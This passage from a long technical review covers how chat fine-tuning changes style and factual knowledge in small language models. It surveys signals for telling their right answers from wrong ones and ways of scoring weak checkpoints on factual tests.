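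They found that LLaMA picked up the style quickly. GPT-4 judged 57% of its answers authoritative in tone before fine-tuning and 99% after fine-tuning on 20 million tokens. When ChatGPT used a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before fine-tuning, 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. A second answer from ChatGPT itself also used a list only 83% of the time, so LLaMA had almost nothing left to copy in its use of lists.

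The problem is easy to see in two answers to the question of how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both methods train a program by reward. REINFORCE adjusts the program according to how well its actions turned out. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes the adjustments less noisy.

ChatGPT gave an overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary, and most of it was correct. The imitation model produced the same three parts in an equally assured tone. But its answer included the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the basic method has no critic. It also distinguished the two methods by whether they learn "the policy and actor" together or separately, although the actor is the policy. Gudibande and colleagues call the answer completely inaccurate. That is slightly too harsh, since the opening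 sentence correctly describes actor-critic as combining an actor with a critic, but a reader who relied on the list would learn nothing true about how the methods differ.

Imitation did work for one narrow task. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten sample questions and had it write 6,000 more in the same style, with short answers such as "Zazu" for the bird in *The Lion King*. Training on these raised the larger LLaMA's accuracy from 20% to 27%, which closed nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT.

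It's less clear whether this added knowledge. Six thousand questions can cover only a tiny part of what people search for, so many of the newly correct answers were probably facts LLaMA already had. The examples may have taught it to reply with a name or a date and stop. Scoring the questions whose answers appeared in the training set separately from the rest would settle this.

The models also copied ChatGPT's tendency to avoid toxic text. Admitting ignorance would have been harder to copy, because the questions that call for it depend on what each model has learned, whereas either model can recognize an offensive request from its wording.

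### Measuring style and facts separately

Gudibande's experiment used different tests for style and for facts, so it can't show how much of a model's change is in style and how much is in facts. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured both on the same scale. They had ChatGPT rewrite each of 1,000 biomedical abstracts several times, changing one thing at a time. One version changed the topic to an unrelated one, such as painting. Two others kept the content but changed the style to casual speech or rap. Another replaced the medical terms with random ones, which kept the form of the text but made it no longer true.

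A model's preference between two versions is the difference between the average log probabilities that it gives them:

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{B})} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i^{A}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i^{B})$$

where $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$ are two versions of the same document and N is the number of documents. If they differ only in style, this measures how much more likely the model finds style A. If they differ only in their facts, it measures how strongly the model prefers the true version.

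The original LLaMA 2 model with 13 billion parameters already preferred academic prose to casual speech by about 0.09 per token, to rap by 0.36, and true abstracts to scrambled ones by 0.50. (These figures follow from the perplexities, or exponentials of the average loss, that Zhang and Wu report.)

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models on up to a million abstracts. The preferences for a biomedical topic and an academic style rose sharply, which accounted for most of the fall in loss on biomedical text. The preference for true statements rose more slowly and accounted for only a small part. On six sets of medical exam questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.1% before fine-tuning and 48.7% after a million abstracts.

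Style, like grammar, affects far more tokens than facts do, which partly explains this result. Two other findings are harder to explain this way. When training was limited to parameters amounting to less than 0.1% of the model, the model learned topic and style about as well as before but far fewer facts. A higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, strengthened the model's preference for the training style without teaching it more facts.

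The preferences for topic and style were strongest in the first ten tokens of a document, where the models learned them from only 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. In a chat model, those tokens open the reply. If fine-tuning mostly changes this opening, a model can start in the voice of a vet addressing a client and then has to continue in that voice with whatever it has learned about dogs.

That last step is an inference, since Zhang and Wu trained on biomedical abstracts, not conversations, though they found the same pattern with court opinions and product reviews. The scrambled abstracts were also odd in ways other than being false, so the measure of factual learning is less reliable than the measure of style.

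### Facts the base model does not know

Chat examples contain many facts, and a weak model won't know most of them. Training it to state those facts might teach it the facts, or might teach it to state things it doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time. Later studies build on their experiment.

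They first had to find out which facts the model had already learned. For each question, they prompted it with ten different sets of worked examples and collected its most probable answer and 16 sampled answers each time. If none of these 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. About 36% of the questions fell into this group. For example, when asked where Benedict is located, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but the correct answer was Hubbard County.

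The researchers then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the resulting models on other questions. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes over the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the models had learned few of them. After 50 passes, the models had learned them all and answered the other questions less accurately.

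A simple linear formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model now answers correctly, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. A model that has learned a training set of only known facts should score about 44%, and one that has learned only unknown facts about 29%. Training on only unknown facts also damaged recall of facts that the base model had reliably known: the model answered 95.6% of questions about them correctly if training stopped early, and 55.8% after 50 passes.

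Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had already known peaked at 93% within the first two passes, as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

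This has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to guess, because every training question got an answer whether or not the model knew it. Or the new facts may have overwritten old ones.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether learning new facts makes a model get old ones wrong because it picks up a habit of guessing or because the new facts interfere with the old. They invented facts about places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning facts like "Bergadena is in Greece" made the model more likely to get real cities like Milan wrong. Learning the same kind of facts about the coded places did almost no damage, even with a million new facts. A habit of guessing should have grown in both cases, so the lost answers probably come from new facts interfering with similar old ones. The result also makes it unlikely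 that the model ran out of capacity.

However, these tests covered only questions that the model used to answer correctly, and the habit of guessing may matter more for questions it never could answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models gave unfamiliar questions the same kind of answer that unfamiliar examples had in training. If those examples all contain a specific name or date, the model should produce one too.

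For a model like nanochat, the habit of answering is probably a bigger problem than the loss of existing knowledge. It trains on each SmolTalk conversation once, which is too little to learn most of the facts in it, so few of those facts can overwrite what it already knows. It also has less knowledge to lose. But one or two passes were enough for Kaplan's model to learn the question format, so nanochat should easily learn the habit of answering from hundreds of thousands of answered questions.

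Developers can reduce the damage by choosing which examples to train on. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* proposes adding a small number of facts the model has already learned late in training. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several ways of limiting fine-tuning data to what the base model has already learned, and cites evidence that training on unfamiliar facts increases false claims in both long and short answers. This filtering is probably harder to apply to a very weak model, because removing every fact it hasn't learned could leave few factual examples to train on.

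### False statements that earn a reward

In those experiments the training answers were true, and the problem arose because the model hadn't already learned them. A model can also learn falsehoods that it generated itself. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found this in reinforcement learning, which often follows chat fine-tuning.

In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to the same question, with reasoning before each one. A program scores the final answers, and the training raises the probability of everything in the better-scoring texts, including the reasoning. In the paper's illustration, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" but writes in its reasoning that Everest is in Arizona. Because the answer is right, the training also makes the sentence about Arizona more likely.

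Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on 3,609 questions each from two sources. One was TriviaQA, and the other was a set of questions about stories that the researchers first taught to the models. A language model picked out the false claims in the reasoning behind correct answers. The researchers turned each claim into a multiple-choice question, with the false claim as one option, and put it to checkpoints from before and after the model had written it. The memorization score of a claim h is

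$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j,h) - a(M_p,h)$$

where $M_p$ is the checkpoint just before the update that rewarded the claim, $M_T$ is the last checkpoint, and a is 1 if the checkpoint picks the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. A positive average means that the models chose the false claims more often after training on them.

The average was 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false claims that the models made about 1,000 other questions that were not part of the training. The models retained claims they had withdrawn later in their own reasoning just as well as claims they had not withdrawn. Between about a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained something false.

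The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, probably because of how this method weights its rewards. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If only one of eight answers is right, that answer gets a weight of 2.65, whereas if seven are right, each of them gets 0.38. A lucky correct answer to a hard question, along with any false reasoning that led to it, therefore has seven times the influence of a correct answer to an easy one.

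The models also became less likely to reject claims they had invented. When the researchers replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", the models chose it an average of 7.23 percentage points less often after training that rewarded the false claim. There was no consistent change on the other 1,000 questions.

Picking a claim from a list is easier than writing it unprompted, so the scores don't measure how often these falsehoods will appear in ordinary answers. But the false claims became much more probable given the original question after the update, which suggests that some will appear. Because the untrained claims belong to different questions, the comparison also doesn't fully separate the effect of rewarding a claim from the effect of simply training on its question.

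All six models had extensive pretraining, so none was undertrained. The one that uses the fewest parameters per token, about one billion, scored highest on both sets of questions. A weak model writes more false statements that training can reward, but it also gets fewer answers right, and the study counted only claims from correct answers. This effect is unlikely to matter much for the $100 nanochat, because its documentation gives a score after reinforcement learning only for maths.

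### Can fine-tuning add knowledge?

Gudibande's and Gekhman's teams both concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use what it has. If they're right, a chat model lacks the same knowledge its base model lacked, and training it on better conversations won't supply that knowledge.

The best recent evidence for this view comes from Kaplan and colleagues. They also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by a larger model, and tested it on facts they had kept out of the training. The base model got 82.0% of these right, and the best version during training got 86.9%. Fine-tuning can't have taught the model those facts, so it must have made existing knowledge easier to reach.

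With ordinary fine-tuning, the gain did not last, and accuracy ended at 79.5%. Meanwhile, the share of answers that a language model preferred in a standard comparison rose from 38.8% to 50.5%. This repeats Gudibande's result in a small modern model, whose answers looked better after training but were slightly less accurate.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the model could learn the question format without learning the facts. When they let only the attention layers change in their first experiment, the model learned the format and kept its old knowledge, but learned just 1% of the new facts. When they let only the feed-forward layers change, it learned 94% of them and forgot as much as before. This fits the earlier evidence that models store facts mainly in the feed-forward layers.

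But the 94% is also evidence against the strong form of the claim. A model that can learn thousands of new facts in fine-tuning is doing more than bringing out what it already knows. It doesn't have to forget much in exchange, either. Kaplan and colleagues froze a copy of the model after one pass over known facts and penalised the model for drifting away from that copy's predictions:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}$$

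The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty that measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frozen copy's, and λ sets its weight. With this penalty, the model learned almost as many new facts, and its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. On Alpaca, the same method ended at 85.2%, above the base model's score.

Kaplan and colleagues tested the new facts with the same questions they had used in training, so the model may have learned to answer those questions without being able to use the facts elsewhere, as happened when other researchers fine-tuned a model on a single wording.

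The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by the same procedure as pretraining, so it can add facts, but ordinary chat training doesn't repeat them enough. In Gaber's experiment, a small model needed hundreds of exposures to learn an invented fact well. If Luxembourg is as common in conversations as in OLMo-2's pretraining text, Minder's 488 million tokens contain about 800 mentions of it. Only some of those would give its currency, and most subjects are much rarer than Luxembourg.

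Text written by a larger model can therefore also teach knowledge if there is enough of it. Pleias, an AI company, and the AI Alliance have released SYNTH, about 75 billion tokens of synthetic text for training small reasoning models from start to finish. It contains almost 80 million samples generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, or about 1,360 per article. Each fact in an article will appear in only some of those samples, but a model trained on SYNTH still gets many more chances to learn it than one trained on a single pass through SmolTalk.

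## Which signals separate a true answer from a false one

A reader with one answer from a weak model can judge the answer by its wording and length, or ask the model to state its confidence. A developer may also be able to read the token probabilities, ask the same question several times, or look the answer up. Each check takes more effort than the one before it, and the easiest ones barely work on small models.

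The usual measure of a signal is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

where s is the value of the signal. AUROC is distinct from calibration. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, a model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero. If it is right 30% of the time and says "30%" after every answer, every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5.

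### An audit of Apple's on-device model

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested four language models of similar size. One was Apple's model of roughly 3 billion parameters, which runs on the user's device and is available to app developers. The other three were open models. Each model rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted ratings of at least 80 as confident.

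One study used 2,900 factual questions from TriviaQA and a multilingual version of MMLU. The Apple model's stated confidence averaged 98.8, and 67.9% of its answers were both confident and wrong. Stated confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating true answers from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.47.

Another 110 questions rested on a false premise, for example by asking about something that does not exist. The model confidently answered 69.1% of these as if the premise were true, and declined or challenged the rest. It declined only 0.7% of 150 comparable questions that had answers.

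The researchers also tested whether features of the text that a user can see distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. They measured 15 such features, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, in 3,019 confident answers. A classifier trained on all 15 reached an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

| | Apple | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
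| Factual answers that were confident and wrong | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| False premises confidently accepted | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| AUROC of the 15 visible features | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The Apple model stands out on false premises, but Gemma does almost as badly on ordinary questions. Pandey and colleagues write that the Apple model's errors are the hardest to spot, although their figure for Gemma is slightly lower. They call 0.55 equivalent to chance because it is below 0.60, the lowest value they consider useful. It is slightly better than chance, but not by enough to help.

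The measured share of wrong answers may be too high, because the grader accepted only answers that matched the expected one almost exactly and probably rejected some right answers that were worded differently. The three other models also ran on hosted servers instead of a user's device. The researchers limit their claims to this one system as it was available to developers at the time, and they did not record which version they tested. The system's model is small but not undertrained, so a nanochat model might give different results.

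### Tone and length

A small chat model mostly copies its hedges from a larger model, so its hedging may be a less useful signal than that of people, who hedge when they are unsure.

In the audit, Pandey and colleagues measured the ratio of hedges to phrases about checking the work in the model's reasoning. This ratio had an AUROC of 0.54 on TriviaQA and 0.59 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Length alone did no better than chance on trivia (0.51) but reached 0.68 on maths, where a long answer is a sign of difficulty because hard problems take more steps than easy ones, while trivia answers don't involve steps.

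Readers rely on tone and length. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. Confidence scores computed from the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so the probabilities contained information that the wording did not convey.

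When the researchers changed the wording, readers trusted explanations that began "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of certainty. This fits the high ratings that crowd workers gave to models that had copied ChatGPT's style.

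A model's tone can help readers judge its answers if it follows the token probabilities. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence score, readers' estimates better separated right answers from wrong ones. A developer could produce this match on purpose, provided the token probabilities are informative.

Longer answers may not always be more persuasive. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge a model's solutions to reasoning problems. They estimated that readers caught 25% of the wrong solutions when these were short, 54% when medium-length and 31% when long. The study included only seven wrong solutions across the three lengths, so the differences may come from the particular problems.

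On hard questions, readers can be worse than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people who saw no explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so these rates don't describe everyday use, but they show how persuasive a common misconception can be. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that the 1,364 participants in an experiment became more confident in their own answers after seeing a model's, especially when the model's stated confidence was included.

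### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes only a few extra tokens and requires no access to its internals. But the number is generated text like the rest of the answer. It would be a good signal if it came from some internal measure of certainty. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right.

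Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with model size.

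For models under 2 billion parameters, the AUROC was close to 0.5. The best result was 0.66, from a model with 14 billion parameters. High accuracy did not guarantee a useful signal. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.51.

Developers can correct overconfidence by rescaling the stated figures on a few hundred questions with known answers. One common method, Platt scaling, replaces a stated confidence c with

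$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a and b are fitted constants. On ARC, this cut the calibration error of the smallest Qwen model from 0.497 to 0.022. Its AUROC stayed at 0.52, because with a positive a the formula never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence. The developer now knows that the model is right about a third of the time, but still can't tell which third.

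Shen then looked for confidence thresholds above which a statistical test could guarantee an error rate below 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold. One of these thresholds let through 99.8% of the answers, so the guarantee came almost entirely from the model's high accuracy.

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found much the same on open-ended trivia. Seven models stated at least 95% confidence in an average of 91.7% of their answers, and two never stated less than 50% in over 500 questions. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. The probability a model assigned to its answer barely predicted the confidence it stated.

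Stated confidence still carried some information, since the seven models' average was lower on harder questions. A different prompt might bring out more of it, but when Cacioli asked for one of ten verbal classes, such as "Almost certain", accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models.

Stated confidence is useful in some models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 88% and a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy across several sets of questions, with stronger correlations in reasoning models. But there is little reason to ask models of the size that hobbyists train how confident they are.

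### Token probability

Token probability costs nothing extra if the developer can see it, but Apple's interface doesn't show it, so the audit could not test it. The usual score is the average log probability of the answer's tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where T is the number of tokens. Averaging avoids penalising long answers, but it can hide a guess. Suppose a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 1% and then adds four tokens at 99% each. The average works out at a typical probability of 40% per token, although the only token that carried the fact was a 1-in-100 guess.

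A second method, P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability the model gives to "true". This takes one more short query. It might work where stated confidence fails, because it uses the whole range of the model's probabilities instead of a number the model writes.

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared both methods on Ministral-3-3B and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. On medical entrance exam questions, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.70 for the small model and 0.67 for the large one, while P(True) had an AUROC of 0.65 for the small model and 0.64 for the large one. The small model also did slightly better on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, P(True) worked much better for GPT-4.1 (0.71) than for Ministral (0.57), which suggests that a small model is worse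 at recognising a misconception it has just repeated.

At the same AUROC, Ministral's accepted answers would be less reliable than GPT-4.1's, because Ministral answered only about 20% of the medical questions correctly and GPT-4.1 about 45%. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.7 allows. Out of 100 answers from Ministral, 12 right and 24 wrong ones would pass, so two thirds of the accepted answers would be false. For GPT-4.1, 27 right and about 17 wrong answers would pass, so a weaker model needs a much better signal for its accepted answers to be as reliable.

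### Agreement between repeated answers

A program can use repeated runs to decide when to decline to answer. Suppose five runs of the question about Anna Weiss give Lyon, Turin, Lyon, Ghent and Lyon. Lyon appears three times, so a program that requires four matching answers would decline, which is right if the model was guessing.

If the model assigns equal probability to 100 cities, the chance that at least four of five answers agree is about 1 in 200,000. If Weiss was born in Turin but the model assigns 60% probability to Lyon, Lyon gets at least four votes 34% of the time. At 95%, this happens 98% of the time, and the program returns a false answer that appears strongly supported.

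In the audit of the Apple model, agreement between five samples had an AUROC of 0.749 on TriviaQA and 0.789 on the maths problems, clearly better than every signal taken from a single answer. Pandey and colleagues then had a program decline to answer whenever the samples disagreed too much, with the threshold set on separate questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but it answered only 28.2% of the questions.

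The test had only 103 questions, so the percentages correspond to small numbers. Without the check, the program gave 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones. With it, the program gave 24 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so it avoided 54 errors but lost 20 right answers. Each question also took five times as much computation with the check, which drains a phone's battery.

The check also cut confident answers to false-premise questions from 75.0% to 2.6%. But with the check, the program declined 72% of ordinary questions too, so the drop is weak evidence that the check detects false premises specifically.

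#### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the blind spot in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took wrong answers from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the original answer. They then used trivia and science questions to test how well several signals separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors.

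| Signal | AUROC, errors that varied | AUROC, errors that never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (10 samples) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy can score below 0.5 at separating right answers from wrong ones because the sampled answers always agree fully on these errors but vary a little for some right answers, which makes the wrong answers look more reliable. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes repetition more likely, so a higher temperature would probably make the answers vary for some of these errors.

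A second model can catch some of the errors that repeated sampling misses. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently gave that answer too in only 9.6% of cases. Adding a second model's activations to the classifier raised its AUROC on these consistent errors to between 0.79 and 0.88.

Tan and colleagues also counted varied and self-consistent errors in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varied errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking for agreement should therefore catch a larger share of a small model's errors than of a large one's.

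#### A cheaper test of stability

Five samples may be too slow for a small device. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) uses only two queries. The program asks the model a multiple-choice question once as usual and once with "I don't know" as an extra option. If the answer changes in any way, the program abstains.

They tested this on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of 100 questions. Added together, the models first gave 956 right and 644 wrong answers. The method removed 322 of the wrong answers and 149 of the right ones. The researchers combine both kinds of failure in a measure called composite risk:

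$$\text{composite risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given} + \text{right answers withheld}}{\text{all questions}}$$

It fell from 40.3% to 29.4%. Asking the models to check their own answers lowered it only to 32.6%.

The models hardly ever chose "I don't know". Of the 322 wrong answers that the method removed, 21 changed to that option and 301 changed to another answer. The extra option therefore works mainly by causing the models to change their guesses. It also moves some of the other options to new letters, which may be enough to change a small model's choice. A test with a meaningless fifth option would show whether the words "I don't know" matter. The researchers did not run this test or compare their method with repeated sampling.

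Half of the wrong answers stayed the same under this method, so it has the same limitation. It helped most where a model did badly, partly because there were more errors to remove. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Qwen3-4B started at 86% accuracy and its composite risk did not improve.

None of these studies tested an undertrained model. An agreement check should work well when such a model has no information about a subject, as with Zucchet's models during the plateau, because its answers will vary. The check should work badly when the model follows a shortcut, as when Chan's early checkpoints favored famous countries, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

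### Checking against a source

Looking an answer up takes more work than any other check because somebody has to find a reliable source for each question. Many evaluators instead use a stronger language model to grade the answer, with or without a reference answer.

Without a reference, the judge can rely only on its own knowledge and the wording. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on pairs of answers to TruthfulQA questions, with the true answer rewritten in uncertain language and the false one in assertive language. The judges still chose the true answer in 92% to 99% of cases.

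Invented references misled the judges much more often. When the false answer cited made-up studies and institutions and the true one was plain, the judges were right in only 79%, 71% and 51% of cases. A warning about this trick raised the figures to 91%, 83% and 75%. Yin and colleagues don't report the judges' accuracy on the original wording, so the exact size of either effect is unclear. But a weak chat model can easily invent a reference, and a judge without a source may reward it for doing so.

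Tone matters more when the judge has no fact to check. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models score job interview answers, and confident answers averaged 3.28 while hedged ones averaged 2.61. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote 504 research papers and had three models review them. Adding hedges lowered the scores. Adding emphatic words did not reliably raise them, and lowered them further in papers full of hedges. Expressing doubt seems to lower scores more than expressing confidence raises them, which puts a weak model that has learned to admit uncertainty at a disadvantage.

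The effect of length depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models preferred answers padded with extra text, Claude preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested a newer kind of judge that outputs only a probability for each option. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both answers were factually correct, so the test measured whether the judge could pick the clearer one. The researchers also found that well-calibrated probabilities did not protect against such biases.

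Telling a true answer from a false one is much easier with a reference answer, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. When Tan and colleagues gave a Llama model the expected answers, a human grader disagreed with its judgments on 1 of 300 samples. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-4o and human graders agreed on 97% of 336 trivia answers.

Even then, the judge's own knowledge can interfere. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers with false ones and told the judges to grade by them. With the true references, accuracy was mostly above 90%. With random replacements on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, but larger models were not always more resistant.

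When someone trains a small model on altered facts and then checks whether it learned them, a judge may mark an altered answer wrong even when it matches the reference. This rarely matters when the references are true. For short answers in such tests, a program that compares the text directly is safer.

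## How to score factual knowledge in a weak model

A checkpoint can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and still fail a multiple-choice question about the same fact, because it may not have learned to read a list of options and reply with a letter. A weak model's score therefore depends on the format of the test as well as on its factual knowledge.

### Three answer formats

In a free-answer test, the model writes a reply, and a program or a judge compares it with a reference answer. This test is closest to what a user sees, and a model will rarely name the right birthplace by luck. But the model also has to give one clear answer and then stop. Erkan, on the research blog of the AI company Aleph Alpha, notes that free replies often contain extra reasoning or several answers, so a program can't easily identify the one to grade. Erkan's remedy is to freeze the model and use the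 test's practice questions to train only ten small vectors that go into its input. In a model with 7 billion parameters, these vectors contain about 42,000 numbers in total. That is too few to store many facts, so a higher score should mostly mean that the model has learned the format.

A letter test lists the options, usually as A to D, and counts whichever letter the model makes most probable as its answer. This is easy to grade, but the model also has to match the right option to its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes evidence that models do this as a separate step, after working out which option is right. An early checkpoint may be able to work out the right option but not its letter. If it gives "A" the highest probability every time, it will score about 25% however many facts it has learned.

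The remaining method, often called the cloze format, scores each candidate answer separately instead of listing the options in the prompt. A program appends each candidate to the question, adds up the log probabilities of the candidate's tokens, and picks the candidate with the highest total. This works on a base model because the model doesn't need chat training or the ability to answer with an option's letter.

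Long answers are a problem for this method, because every extra token lowers the total. Suppose the question is which country has Kinshasa as its capital. The model gives "Kenya", a single token, a log probability of −3.9, and gives the six tokens of "the Democratic Republic of the Congo" a total of −4.3. Kenya wins on the total, but the right answer wins easily on the average per token, which is −0.7. Averaging has the opposite bias, since the last words of a long name are easy to predict once it has begun. Another option is to subtract the answer's log probability after a neutral prompt:

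$$s(a) = \ln p(a \mid \text{question}) - \ln p(a \mid \text{"Answer:"})$$

This measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, so an answer doesn't score higher just because it is common. The three rules can pick different answers from the same probabilities, so a published score means little unless the scoring rule is reported with it.

### When the letter format hides a fact

In *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) found that many of the partly trained models they tested could pick out the right answer by its text but failed to give its letter. After they fine-tuned the models on a separate set of multiple-choice questions, letter scores improved on all but one of their tests. They argue that this separates what a checkpoint knows from its ability to follow the format. The fine-tuning questions have to cover different facts from the test, or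 the training may also teach the model the answers.

A competition on testing models early in training faced the same difficulty. According to *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, a report by the organisers at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, participants received six models with saved checkpoints and had to design science tests on which scores rose steadily from early in training. The organisers' own starting point was MMLU in the cloze format, which gave informative learning curves where the letter format did not.

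Two hobby models suggest how large the effect can be. *gpt2-124m-fineweb* describes a 124-million-parameter model trained on 7.3 billion tokens for about $6. Before any chat training, the model scored 45.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze format with a correction for length. The $100 nanochat has over four times as many parameters and trained on 50% more text, but it scored only 38.8% when it had to answer with letters. This isn't a clean comparison because the runs differ in other ways, but it would be odd for the smaller model to know more science.

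nanochat's exam prompts already make some allowance for this. They put the letter after each option instead of before it, because small models find it easier to connect the two in that order.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

The $100 nanochat scored 31.5% on MMLU. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so most of that score could be luck. The usual correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

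$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

For MMLU, the chance-corrected score is (0.3151 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.087. The nanochat documentation reports five test scores for the chat model and a summary figure, ChatCORE, of 0.0884, which equals the unweighted average of the five corrected scores.

| Test | Chance | Accuracy | Corrected score |
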